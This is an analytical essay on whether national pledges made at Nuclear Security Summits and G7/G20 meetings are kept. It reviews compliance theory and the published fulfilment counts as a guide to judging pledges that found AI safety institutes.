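# Are Summit Pledges Kept? The Nuclear Security Summits and the G20 as Precedents for AI Safety Institutes

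## What summit-timed pledges are and where they have been made

A summit-timed pledge is a commitment that a government announces at or shortly before a meeting of national leaders. The pledge may be to ratify a treaty, pay into a fund, shut down a reactor or found an institute, and it rarely has legal force. Since 2023, several governments have used summits on artificial intelligence (AI) to announce new public bodies that test advanced AI systems. Those bodies are only a few years old, so evidence of how such pledges turn out has to come from older summits. Between 2010 and 2016, about fifty countries brought national pledges to four Nuclear Security Summits, which aimed to keep terrorists from obtaining the materials for nuclear weapons. The G7 and the G20, two informal groups of large economies, issue joint pledges, which researchers at the University of Toronto count and score.

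### How officials prepare a summit

Leaders do little of the negotiating themselves. Joan Rohlfing, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says in *Nuclear Security Summits* that leaders had only a few hours together on the subject at the last nuclear summit, in 2016. Their officials had already settled most of the texts in private, a process that could start years before a summit.

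A sherpa, named after the Himalayan mountain guides, is a senior official who can speak for the leader abroad and make ministries at home deliver what the leader promises. A deputy, the sous-sherpa, usually handles the substance. Laura Holgate of the National Security Council, the American sous-sherpa for the nuclear summits, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that many sherpa meetings were spent on speaking order, seating and the size of delegations, while the sous-sherpas worked on the joint text and on identifying national pledges. The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summit 2016 listed four sherpa meetings in the preceding eighteen months, in Washington, Thailand, Lithuania and Kazakhstan, with a fifth due in Sweden and a last one at the summit venue.

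A summit's main joint text is the communiqué, which all participants agree by consensus. One government's objection can hold it up, so drafters hedge its commitments. Participants in the 2010 nuclear summit added a more detailed plan to their communiqué, the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*. It covered research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium (HEU), a material usable in nuclear weapons. The participating states promised to "consider, where appropriate" converting these reactors to a safer fuel, and only where this was "technically and economically feasible".

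A national announcement needs nobody else's consent and can be much more definite. Diehl and Humphrey's *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* reports that at the same meeting Mexico agreed with the United States and Canada to convert its research reactor and give up all its HEU, with American and Canadian money.

Officials use "deliverable" to mean any concrete result they prepare to announce at a summit. It can be one country's promise, a statement by several countries or the joint text itself. When the United States objected in November 2025 to a G20 declaration it had not agreed to, a White House official complained that the group by tradition issues "only consensus deliverables" (The Wire, *With US Absent, G20 Adopts Declaration That Skirts Global Wars*).

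### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama announced the first of these summits in a speech in Prague in April 2009, and set the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years. Holgate says the summits involved heads of government because specialists already knew how to protect uranium and plutonium, but the political will was missing for hard and often expensive decisions, such as closing a facility.

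The American organisers wanted a group small enough for a real discussion and chose about fifty countries, which together held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The list included both nuclear-armed states and states with only small civilian programmes. It left out Iran, North Korea and Syria, which the Obama administration believed were violating their international obligations. The outline below follows the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

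| Summit | Dates | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 countries, the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the European Union | Communiqué, Work Plan, first house gifts |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 countries, the same three organisations and Interpol | Communiqué, house gifts, 13 gift baskets |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | The same 53 countries and four organisations | Communiqué, house gifts, 14 gift baskets |
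| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 countries (Russia stayed away) and the same four organisations | Communiqué, house gifts, 21 gift baskets, action plans for five international bodies |

A house gift is a voluntary commitment that a country brings to a Nuclear Security Summit. The hosts actively sought these commitments. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told reporters at the end of the 2010 summit that the United States had used it "shamelessly as a forcing event" to ask for them (White House, *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*). American embassies made many of the requests formally to their host governments, and senior officials called their counterparts directly. Sometimes they offered technical help, sometimes only encouragement. Holgate adds that Obama's personal popularity helped,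 since leaders who did not worry much about nuclear terrorism still wanted to attend.

Accounts differ on how many countries responded. Samore said at the briefing that almost every country had come with something new. Minutes later, Holgate counted about 30 of the 50 participants. Later tallies for 2010 also vary. The Arms Control Association counts 67 measures from 30 countries, while the organisers of the Nuclear Security Summit 2016 count more than 70 from 32.

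Fulfilment rates are hard to interpret partly because a summit pledge can be something a country has already done. Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *Commonly Used Terms*, a glossary for reporters, defines a house gift as a national "commitment or accomplishment". The Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security*, a news report on the 2010 summit, says 29 countries announced measures they had taken or planned to take. For example, American and Chilean teams removed highly enriched uranium from two sites in Chile in February 2010, but the US Department of Energy held the announcement until shortly before the April summit. Counting completed work like this as a pledge will produce a high fulfilment rate, whether or not the summit had any effect.

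At the 2012 Seoul summit, participants added the gift basket, a voluntary joint commitment by a group of countries. In one basket, nineteen states promised to build up their capacity against nuclear smuggling and to pass new laws on it by the 2014 summit. Of the 53 countries at Seoul, 48 joined at least one basket. Rohlfing argues that baskets let willing governments go further together than the communiqué, which is limited to what the most reluctant participant will accept. Critics replied that this produces a patchwork of commitments, which is poorly suited to a problem where a single theft from the weakest site could be catastrophic. Rohlfing accepts part of the criticism and argues that baskets work only alongside rules that everyone shares.

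Sources disagree on the number of gift baskets, as they do on the number of house gifts. For 2016, the Arms Control Association gives 21, while Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* gives 13. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 distinct commitments across all four summits.

None of these commitments was legally binding as a summit pledge. The Work Plan is a "political commitment" that states carry out "on a voluntary basis", and the communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2010) has the same qualification. A government that broke a pledge faced no court or penalty, only the mild pressure of reporting on its promises at the next summit. All the states filed progress reports at Seoul. That pressure was temporary, since the leaders agreed that the 2016 meeting would be the last in this format.

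A voluntary pledge can lead to a legal duty. Many governments promised to ratify a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The treaty had covered material in international transport, and the amendment extended it to material in domestic use and storage. Unlike the promise, ratification bound governments under international law. The amendment came into force in May 2016, a few weeks after the final summit.

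### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union is also represented. Six of the countries first met in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia was a member from 1998 until the others excluded it in 2014. The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs in *France's action in the G7* (2026). One member chairs it each year, hosts the summit and provides the staff.

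The G20 works similarly, with a wider membership that includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors and became a leaders' summit in 2008, during the financial crisis. It has no charter, treaty or secretariat either, and the *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), from South Africa's G20 Presidency, found that members were keen to keep it informal. Three quarters of them thought it had become less effective over time, and they blamed geopolitical tension, an overlong agenda and weak follow-through from one year to the next.

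Both groups typically issue a long joint text full of collective pledges. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, counted 174 in the declaration of the 2024 G20 summit, down from 242 the year before. They call these commitments "politically binding", meaning that leaders have staked only their reputations on them.

A country that brings a house gift chooses the task and the wording, so it can pick something easy, but an outsider can usually tell whether it has done what it promised. A collective pledge is a compromise among all members and applies to each of them, including some that may have been lukewarm about it. It seldom specifies what each member must do by what date. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to work out what the pledge requires of each member, as the Toronto researchers do when they score a selection of pledges country by country.

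Collective pledges also depend on agreement, which has become harder to reach. At Évian in June 2026, the G7 issued a series of joint statements but, for the second year running, no final communiqué, according to *What Does G7 Do*, by the American think tank CFR. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the others adopted a declaration without American or Argentine support. The hosts called this "sufficient consensus", which Gu (2025), in *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means*, contrasts with the old rule that no member present objects. A government can announce a national pledge without such agreement, even at a summit where members agree on nothing else.

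### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Like the nuclear summits, they combined joint texts with separate announcements by individual governments. Several governments announced AI safety institutes, which are government bodies set up to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the days around Bletchley, and others followed. Some institutes have since changed their names. A promise to found an institute resembles the nuclear summits' house gifts in form, because a single government chooses it, words it and times it to a summit. Some governments also promised new institutions at the nuclear summits. In 2012 Brazil, Chile, Malaysia and Nigeria pledged to set up national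 centres to support nuclear security, and in 2016 Morocco agreed to create a nuclear safety and security agency.

### Four meanings of "implemented"

Governments and researchers often describe a summit pledge as "implemented", a word that can cover four separate claims. One of the best-known "house gifts", as individual countries' pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits were called, illustrates the differences between them. At the 2010 summit, Ukraine announced that it would ship about 236 pounds (107 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium (HEU) to Russia by the end of 2012.

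Ukraine kept its pledge early. The Arms Control Association lists the removal of all the country's HEU among the accomplishments by the Seoul summit in March 2012. But whether a pledge counts as kept always depends on how the government phrased it. Russia's pledges in 2010 included signing a protocol with the United States under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. The two governments signed it at the summit, though nobody expected the disposal to start before 2018. Russia therefore fulfilled the pledge as worded on the day it was made, before either country had disposed of any of the plutonium.

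A list of completed pledges does not show whether the summit caused them or sped them up, because it does not show what would have happened without the summit. American officials had been negotiating with Ukraine over its uranium for more than ten years before 2010. The summit may have finally closed the deal, or it may only have given both sides a good day to announce a deal that was nearly ready. Samore maintained that the meeting forced decisions on projects that had been "lingering for years", which is plausible, though one would expect an organiser to say so.

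Some kept pledges are more likely to last than others. Uranium that has left a country is unlikely to return, and Holgate, looking back ten years after the last summit, considers many of the pledges irreversible. Other pledges need renewing every year. A training centre can open on time and then lose its budget, and a later government can repeal a regulation. An AI safety institute is vulnerable in the same way, because it needs money, staff and a mandate long after the summit.

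Ukraine's uranium went to facilities that American officials considered more secure, but they were in Russia, which already had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material. The gain in safety therefore depended on security at the Russian sites, which Ukraine's pledge did not cover. What the summits could achieve was also limited, even if every government kept its word, because they concentrated on civilian material. By Rohlfing's figures, about 83 percent of the world's weapons-usable stock was in military and other non-civilian programmes.

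## Why a summit date might cause action, or only collect plans already made

Suppose governments announce 100 pledges at a summit and have kept 90 of them by the next one, two years later. Suppose also that they would have completed 75 of these measures by then without the summit. The fulfilment rate is 90 percent, but the summit added only 15 measures.

An observer sees only the 90 completed measures, and the fulfilment rate would be the same whether the summit added all of them or none. The summit's measured effect also depends on the date of the comparison. If governments would have completed the other 15 measures a year later anyway, the summit changed only the timing.

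| Date of comparison | Completed with the summit | Completed without it | Added by the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next summit | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| One year after that | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Removing highly enriched uranium early can matter a great deal, much more than opening a training centre a year early. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) points out that Ukraine had shipped out its highly enriched uranium before the conflict over Crimea began. If the material had still been there, the instability would have made theft more likely.

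### How a summit could speed up action

Officials who worked on the nuclear summits often start by saying that a summit sets a deadline. In remarks that NTI published before the 2014 summit, an American official described a leaders' meeting as an "action-forcing event" for officials and for "sluggish bureaucracies". Ministries can put off work that has no fixed date, but a leader attending a summit needs something to announce. If this is how summits work, governments should complete many measures in the last weeks before a meeting and slow down afterwards. A commentary on the 2010 summit from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that such a slowdown did occur, with many governments unwilling to do enough once their leaders had gone home.

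Leaders also care how they look to each other. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, an adviser to Obama, told the Council on Foreign Relations before the third summit that leaders want "to be proud in front of their peers" of what they have done. This motive presumably favours measures that are easy to see and explain, such as removing a country's last uranium, over dull ones, such as better record-keeping at a storage site.

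A leader can also overrule slow ministries. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports from interviews with Samore and others that the hope of influencing bureaucracies at home was a major reason for inviting leaders. Gill (2020), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the summits, argues that they involved the whole of government in a subject that specialists might otherwise have kept discussing slowly among themselves. A leader's attention should help most where a project is technically ready but two ministries disagree about it or neither will pay, but it can do little for a country without trained staff.

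The nuclear summits were also a series, which gave a government with an unkept promise a reason to act before the next one. Cann and colleagues describe an "implied expectation" that leaders would discuss their progress when they met again. Governments rejected a template for progress reports at an early planning meeting for the Seoul summit, and they resisted having to report on promises that were not binding. Even so, more than 90 percent of participants filed reports in 2012 and again in 2014, by Cann and colleagues' count. Other accounts put the figure for Seoul, the 2012 summit, at 100 percent.

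Most of these descriptions come from people who organised or advised on the summits. They show what the organisers were trying to do, and they lead to predictions that outsiders can check.

### The selection effect

The 75 measures in the example illustrate a selection effect, a high fulfilment rate that arises because governments pledge what they already plan to do. Political scientists have argued about this effect for decades, mostly in relation to treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) started from a finding that few scholars disputed, that states generally comply with the treaties they sign despite little enforcement. Some scholars had concluded that enforcement was unnecessary.

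Downs and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this inference with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to show that cutting the music budget does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has kept its funding. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, so she can learn very little from the number of mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

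Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. By a treaty's depth, Downs and colleagues mean how much it makes states change their behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if the treaty had not existed. Measuring depth takes some guesswork, because no one can observe what states would have done. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend in the years before it, as a rough baseline.

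They expect shallow treaties because of an argument from game theory. Suppose two countries each impose tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from a mutual cut, but each would gain even more by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cut. The only deterrent is retaliation, in which the injured side raises its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. In their numerical example, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. So where enforcement is weak, most treaties should be shallow, and countries should mostly comply with them.

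The record they review fits this fairly well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before ratification. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms froze the number of long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. In trade and European integration, where commitments did deepen, governments also strengthened enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit some awkward cases around the end of the Cold War, when governments agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in Europe, shrink conventional forces there and cut strategic arsenals, all without strong enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system, whose plans would have been the baseline, was disappearing, so nobody can say how deep these treaties were.

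Pledges timed to a summit carry no penalty for breaking them, so on this theory they should be shallow. The joint results of the 2010 nuclear summit seem shallow. The Stanley Center's *Planning for Success at the 2012 Seoul* notes that the leaders agreed on no minimum level of protection for weapons-usable material and no date for ending the civilian use of highly enriched uranium. House gifts, which countries announced individually, varied more in how much change they required. Those that reported completed work required no further change, although officials may have hurried to finish that work in time for the summit.

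Downs and colleagues limit their argument to agreements in which each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply, so one part of their theory applies less well here. A country that has promised to ship out unwanted uranium at American expense gains little by breaking its word. It may keep a demanding promise without any threat of punishment, so a lack of enforcement does not prove that house gifts were shallow. Whether they were shallow still depends on what each country would have done anyway.

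### The managerial reply

Downs and colleagues were criticising what they called the managerial school, whose members see broken commitments as problems to solve rather than offences to punish. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had set out much of that school's case three years earlier, and several of its points can serve as replies to the selection argument.

Most importantly, governments do not arrive at a negotiation with fixed plans. To prepare a position, ministries must bargain with each other, and through this they "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". The American position on protecting the ozone layer had to pass through the departments of State, Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and others. By the time a government signs, it may want what the treaty requires partly because of the negotiation. This weakens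 the Montreal example. The UN's environment programme convened its first meeting on the ozone layer in 1977, ten years before the protocol, so some of the cuts made before ratification may have resulted from the talks. Measuring change from the day of signature will miss such effects.

Chayes and Chayes also doubt that states usually break commitments on purpose. They argue that more often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise, or the change takes longer than the treaty allows. A government that promises to cut pollution, for example, has to control power stations and drivers, which requires laws, inspectors and technical judgment. If they are right, unkept summit pledges should be more common in poorer countries and for technically difficult tasks, and outside help should improve fulfilment more than pressure does. Downs and colleagues accept that such cases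 exist but give examples of deliberate cheating, including warships that Japan built far above their declared size under the naval treaty of the 1920s.

The two sides also disagree about loose agreements. Chayes and Chayes think a vague text can start "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Downs and colleagues see little evidence that states move from vague texts to demanding commitments without stronger enforcement. The nuclear summits give some support to both views, since many governments began with a promise and later ratified a binding amendment, while the communiqués remained cautious.

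Chayes and Chayes are sceptical of compliance statistics in general. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. In their view, nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with international agreements, and the belief that states usually comply is a working assumption. Summit pledges are easier to count because they can be listed, but the total still depends on what the list includes.

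### Does the promise constrain, or only identify the willing?

In a dispute over a monetary rule, researchers have tried to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of wanting to make it. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary, permanent and legally binding, but the Fund rarely punishes violations.

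Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used data on 133 countries, averaging 20 years each, to compare those that had accepted Article VIII with those that had not, controlling for economic conditions such as growth, the balance of payments and the volatility of trade prices. The estimated probability of imposing restrictions was 0.87 for a typical country that had not accepted the article and 0.69 for an otherwise identical country that had. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last had restrictions, and it almost vanished after six. Simmons attributes the difference to reputation, since a government that has made a public commitment has more to lose with investors if it breaks it.

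Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and found that most of the change came too early to be an effect of accepting the article. Starting about four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The Fund encouraged this order, because it usually pressed members to remove their restrictions before urging them to accept the article.

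Ordinary regression can allow for economic growth, but not for a government's private commitment to open markets, because nobody has measured it. The model in von Stein's article therefore includes two terms for unmeasured factors. The term μ covers those that make a state more willing to sign, and ε covers those that make it more likely to impose restrictions. If μ and ε are unrelated, the ordinary estimate is sound. If they are negatively correlated, the governments keenest to sign also tend to be those least inclined to impose restrictions, and the ordinary estimate of the treaty's effect wrongly includes the effect of their attitudes. The estimated correlation was −0.53 among signatories and −0.34 among non-signatories, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

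Once the model allowed for these hidden factors, acceptance reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened governments. The reforms that came before acceptance were demanding, so only governments that meant to comply were likely to complete them, and investors could infer something about a government's intentions from its acceptance.

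In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply published alongside the article, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that selection was a real problem. But they argued that a promise can both screen and constrain, since a government that signs in good faith may be tempted to break its word when conditions change. They also thought that reforms before signature might count as an effect of the treaty if a government was preparing for a commitment it expected to make. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and offered evidence against it. Countries behaved best in the year of signature and somewhat worse afterwards, which is odd if they were building a reputation. Long before signing was in prospect, future signatories also differed from countries that never signed.

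The statistical part of the reply is harder to dismiss. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with the hidden correlations set to zero and changed nothing else. The estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two original studies therefore came from other technical choices, especially how each handled the time since the last restriction. They also showed that one variable in the model predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable.

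For their own estimate, they took 66 countries that had accepted Article VIII and looked for a match for each among countries that had not. A match had to have imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years and be similar in wealth, trade and other respects. They found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after acceptance, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions. The 95 percent confidence interval, 3.9 to 43.1 points, includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27.

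Matching has a weakness too, because it assumes that paired countries have no important unmeasured differences. Simmons and Hopkins tried to account for political will by using related policies, such as openness to foreign capital, but this can only reduce the problem. About two thirds of the matched signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed, a far larger share than in von Stein's wider group. They seem to have been late reformers, so signing could change the most for them. On balance, the commitment probably constrained some governments for a year or two, but nobody has settled by how much.

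A summit pledge should have a smaller effect than accepting Article VIII, because it is rarely binding or permanent and investors are unlikely to monitor it. Selection also works differently. The IMF screened countries by urging them to sign only when they were ready, whereas a reluctant government could take part in a nuclear summit and pledge something easy as its house gift.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

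The most direct evidence is a plan dated before the summit. If a budget, contract or draft law already gave a completion date, it can be compared with the actual one. The document has to predate the host's first requests, since a plan written a month before the meeting may be a response to them. Even an older plan doesn't prove that the summit only collected what was already going to happen. Ukraine's uranium, for example, had been under negotiation for a long time without progress. A funded project that was on schedule would probably have gone ahead anyway. One that had missed several earlier dates and then finished just before a summit is better evidence that the summit helped.

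Comparable countries that were not invited would show what happens without a summit. If they ratified the same treaty or converted similar reactors at the same pace, the summit probably added little. But hosts do not choose guests at random. The countries at the first nuclear summit held nearly all the world's weapons-usable material, so hardly any similar countries were left outside. Simmons and Hopkins had a similar problem. They estimated that the average signatory had a 43 percent chance of accepting Article VIII in the period they studied, against 2 percent for the average candidate for comparison, so most candidates were too different to use. In nuclear security, the comparison is more promising for treaty ratification, which was open to many states outside the summits, than for the removal of material. Statistical studies of G7 and G20 pledges also have difficulty finding comparable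 outsiders, since both groups consist of large economies.

Completion dates offer another test. If governments were only announcing existing plans, they should have finished the work at fairly steady intervals, whereas a deadline effect would produce a cluster of completions just before each summit. But a ministry can also create a cluster by holding back something almost ready, as the United States did when it delayed announcing its removal of uranium from Chile. Researchers therefore need the date of the work itself and the number of completions in the months around the summit. There will be unusually few completions after the summit if it brought work forward, and unusually few before the cluster if ministries saved up finished projects.

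The last test is whether progress slowed after a series of summits ended, which can be checked for the nuclear summits but not for the G7 or G20. Cann and colleagues warned in March 2016 that the pressure to complete measures before the next meeting was about to disappear. If that pressure had mattered, progress should have slowed after the final summit, whereas plans made independently of the summits should have continued as before. A slowdown could also have another cause, because the number of countries with weapons-usable material had already fallen from 32 to 24 between 2010 and the end of 2015, and the remaining cases were likely to be harder. The size and length of a slowdown would help show whether the summits had only brought work forward or had produced work that governments would otherwise never have done. In the first case, progress should fall below its pre-2010 pace for a while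 and then recover. In the second, it should return to roughly that pace without first dropping below it.

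## Counts of fulfilled pledges from the Nuclear Security Summits

Most of the published figures on house gifts come from a small group of analysts in Washington. Michelle Cann of the Partnership for Global Security and Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, both non-profits, assessed the summits in a series of reports up to 2016, with various co-authors. Davenport and two others wrote a final report in 2018. In March 2012 the team checked each pledge from the first summit and counted how many of them governments had kept. The later reports mostly list what governments said they had done, so their much larger totals cannot be used to calculate a fulfilment rate.

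### The 2012 count

For the 2012 study, Cann and colleagues took their list of pledges from two documents that the White House released after the 2010 summit: a summary of the pledges of 29 countries and the IAEA, and the American national statement. Other leaders may have promised more in their own statements, but most governments did not publish those statements. The United States, as host, therefore strongly influenced which pledges the analysts could count.

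For each pledge, the analysts looked for evidence that the country had done what the White House text described. They relied mainly on public sources such as treaty records, IAEA reports and press releases. They also used replies to a questionnaire that the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental experts, had sent to all 47 participating countries in autumn 2010. They classed each pledge as completed, in progress, or no progress evident. By February 2012, a month before the Seoul summit, governments had completed about 80 percent of more than 60 pledges and were working on another 16 percent.

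*2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann, 2012), a paper from the same month, lists 68 pledges, 67 from countries and one from the IAEA. Of these, 56 (82 percent) were complete, 11 were in progress and one showed no progress.

| Type of pledge | Completed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying treaties | 6 | 11 |
| Removing or securing highly enriched uranium and plutonium | 5 | 7 |
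| Converting or closing reactors | 1 | 5 |
| Funding the IAEA or inviting its security reviews | 11 | 11 |
| Training centres, conferences and related support | 16 | 17 |
| New national laws | 3 | 3 |
| Joining or supporting the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary group of countries | 7 | 7 |
| Preventing smuggling | 5 | 5 |
| Extending the Global Partnership, a G8 fund for securing dangerous materials | 2 | 2 |
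| All | 56 | 68 |

(Cann's own summary has ten completed pledges in the IAEA row, but her detailed list has eleven, and only eleven gives the total of 56.)

The first three rows, which cover treaties, materials and reactors, contained all 11 pledges still in progress. Governments had completed 12 of the 23 pledges in those rows, or 52 percent, and 44 of the 45 others. The overall completion rate therefore depends heavily on which kinds of pledges governments made. More promises in Washington to host workshops would have raised it, and more promises to convert reactors would have lowered it.

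Cann points out that converting a reactor is technically complex and takes long, careful negotiation. This fits the managerial school's view that governments often fall behind because a task is difficult. Lack of money explains less, since rich countries made six of the 11 pledges in progress, including three by the United States, although they had also made many of the pledges overall.

### How the analysts coded individual pledges

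The codes are easier to judge from single cases.

| Pledge in 2010 | Code in early 2012 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: removed all its highly enriched uranium in March 2010 | Completed | The last 18 kilograms had left before the summit |
| Britain: ratify the UN convention on nuclear terrorism | Completed | Britain had ratified it in September 2009 |
| Ukraine: remove all its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit | In progress | More than half had gone |
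| Canada: return spent uranium fuel to the United States | In progress | The programme was due to run until 2018 |
| United States: speed up ratification of two treaties | In progress (two entries) | The administration had sent bills to Congress, which had not passed them |
| China: announce cooperation on a training centre | Completed | China had signed an agreement with the United States, but building had not begun |
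| South Korea: host the 2012 summit | Completed | The summit was still days away |
| Kazakhstan: consider a training centre | No progress evident | No news of the centre since the summit |

Chile and Britain had already fulfilled their pledges when their leaders arrived in Washington. According to the dates in the two publications, at least six other completed pledges had also been fulfilled by then. Finland had hosted an IAEA security review in June 2009, Italy and the United Arab Emirates had signed port-security agreements with the United States, and Armenia, Egypt and Malaysia had passed new laws.

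The code "in progress" covers very different situations. Ukraine was on course, with more than $60 million in expected American aid, and finished in March 2012. The analysts took the Seoul summit as Ukraine's deadline, although other accounts give the end of 2012. Canada could not have finished by 2012, because its prime minister had announced a programme lasting until 2018. The programme was still under way in 2016, when the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), a digest of national progress reports, listed four Canadian shipments of uranium and a further set due to begin that year. The American ratifications had no deadline and had stalled. Davenport's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (2016) reports that the United States completed one of them, the amendment on protecting nuclear material, in July 2015, more than five years after promising it. A more informative count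 would separate pledges that were late from those that were not yet due.

Whether a pledge counted as fulfilled depended heavily on its wording. China had promised only to announce cooperation on a centre, so an agreement signed in January 2011 was enough, although the centre did not open until 18 March 2016, less than two weeks before the last summit. The United States had said it was requesting a record budget for nuclear security work abroad, and the analysts coded this as completed even though Congress did not support the full request. Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" a centre was even weaker, yet it is the only pledge on the list with no progress. Cann suggests that this may be due to the weak wording and the number of similar centres other countries were building.

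The analysts judged treaty pledges more strictly than their wording required. Australia had promised to "move toward" ratifying the convention on nuclear terrorism, and its parliament passed the necessary law on 28 February 2012. The analysts still counted the pledge as in progress because Australia had not yet ratified the convention. They also classified Canada's promise to pay for removing uranium from Mexico and Vietnam inconsistently, as complete in Cann's paper and in progress in the joint study. Reclassifying one pledge changes the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

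Promises of money were hard to verify. Belgium had pledged $300,000 to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, and Norway $3.3 million over four years. The analysts coded both pledges as completed because IAEA reports named the two countries as contributors, but those reports do not list the amounts. Norway's four years had also not yet passed.

The fulfilment rate omits some clear successes and failures because they were not on the White House list. Belarus, which had not attended the summit, promised in December 2010 to send all its highly enriched uranium to Russia before the Seoul meeting. It abandoned the promise the following year, after sending more than 84 kilograms. Poland, which had attended, shipped out more than 450 kilograms of spent fuel in the year to October 2010.

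### From 80 percent to more than 90

In a 2016 study, Cann and colleagues reported that governments made 60 house gifts in 2010 and had fulfilled more than 90 percent of them by the Seoul summit. The summit took place only a few weeks after the cut-off for the earlier figure of about 80 percent. Cann and colleagues do not list the 60 pledges or explain why the two figures differ.

Part of the rise is real. Both Ukraine and Mexico got rid of the last of their highly enriched uranium in March 2012, as one would expect if the summit worked as a deadline. But late completions can hardly account for all of it. On Cann's list of 68, the rate passes 90 percent only with 62 completed pledges, six more than in February. Of the 12 that were still open, six were certainly still open at Seoul:

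- France ratified the amendment on protecting nuclear material only after the summit.
- Argentina did not join the convention on nuclear terrorism until 2016.
- Canada was still returning uranium in 2016.
- The United States had ratified neither of its two treaties and had no suitable fuel for its six remaining uranium reactors, which accounts for three pledges.

The other six would all have had to be finished within weeks, including the Kazakh promise to consider a centre.

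A change in the list or the rules is more likely. Without the 13 American entries, governments had completed 46 of 55 pledges by February, and four more would have brought the rate to 91 percent. The analysts may also have become more lenient about promises to "move toward" ratification. In either case, the difference between the two figures would not measure how much governments achieved in the last weeks before Seoul.

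The White House published its own count in a fact sheet two days before the final summit. It reported that governments had implemented "over three-quarters" of more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits. President Obama gave the leaders nearly the same numbers, "some 260" and "three-quarters", in remarks published by the White House (2016). The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, has a copy of the fact sheet that reads "nearly three-quarters". The fact sheet does not list the pledges, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

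If the official count and the 2016 study are both roughly correct, governments kept a smaller share of their later pledges. Three quarters of the 260 pledges is 195. At least 54 of those would be house gifts from 2010, which leaves about 141 kept out of the 200 pledges made in 2012 and 2014, or 70 percent. The 2010 pledges reached 80 or 90 percent in less than two years, so lack of time does not explain the drop well. Governments may have done the easy projects first, or the officials may have counted more strictly than the analysts did.

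### Why the analysts left out the communiqués

Cann and colleagues did not score the promises in the 2010 communiqué and Work Plan. Both texts were hedged and set no measurable goals for individual countries, so a government could claim to have kept many of the promises without doing anything new. Excluding them was reasonable, but the published rates therefore cover only the most concrete promises, which countries had chosen for themselves. Rates for everything that leaders endorsed at the summits would probably be lower.

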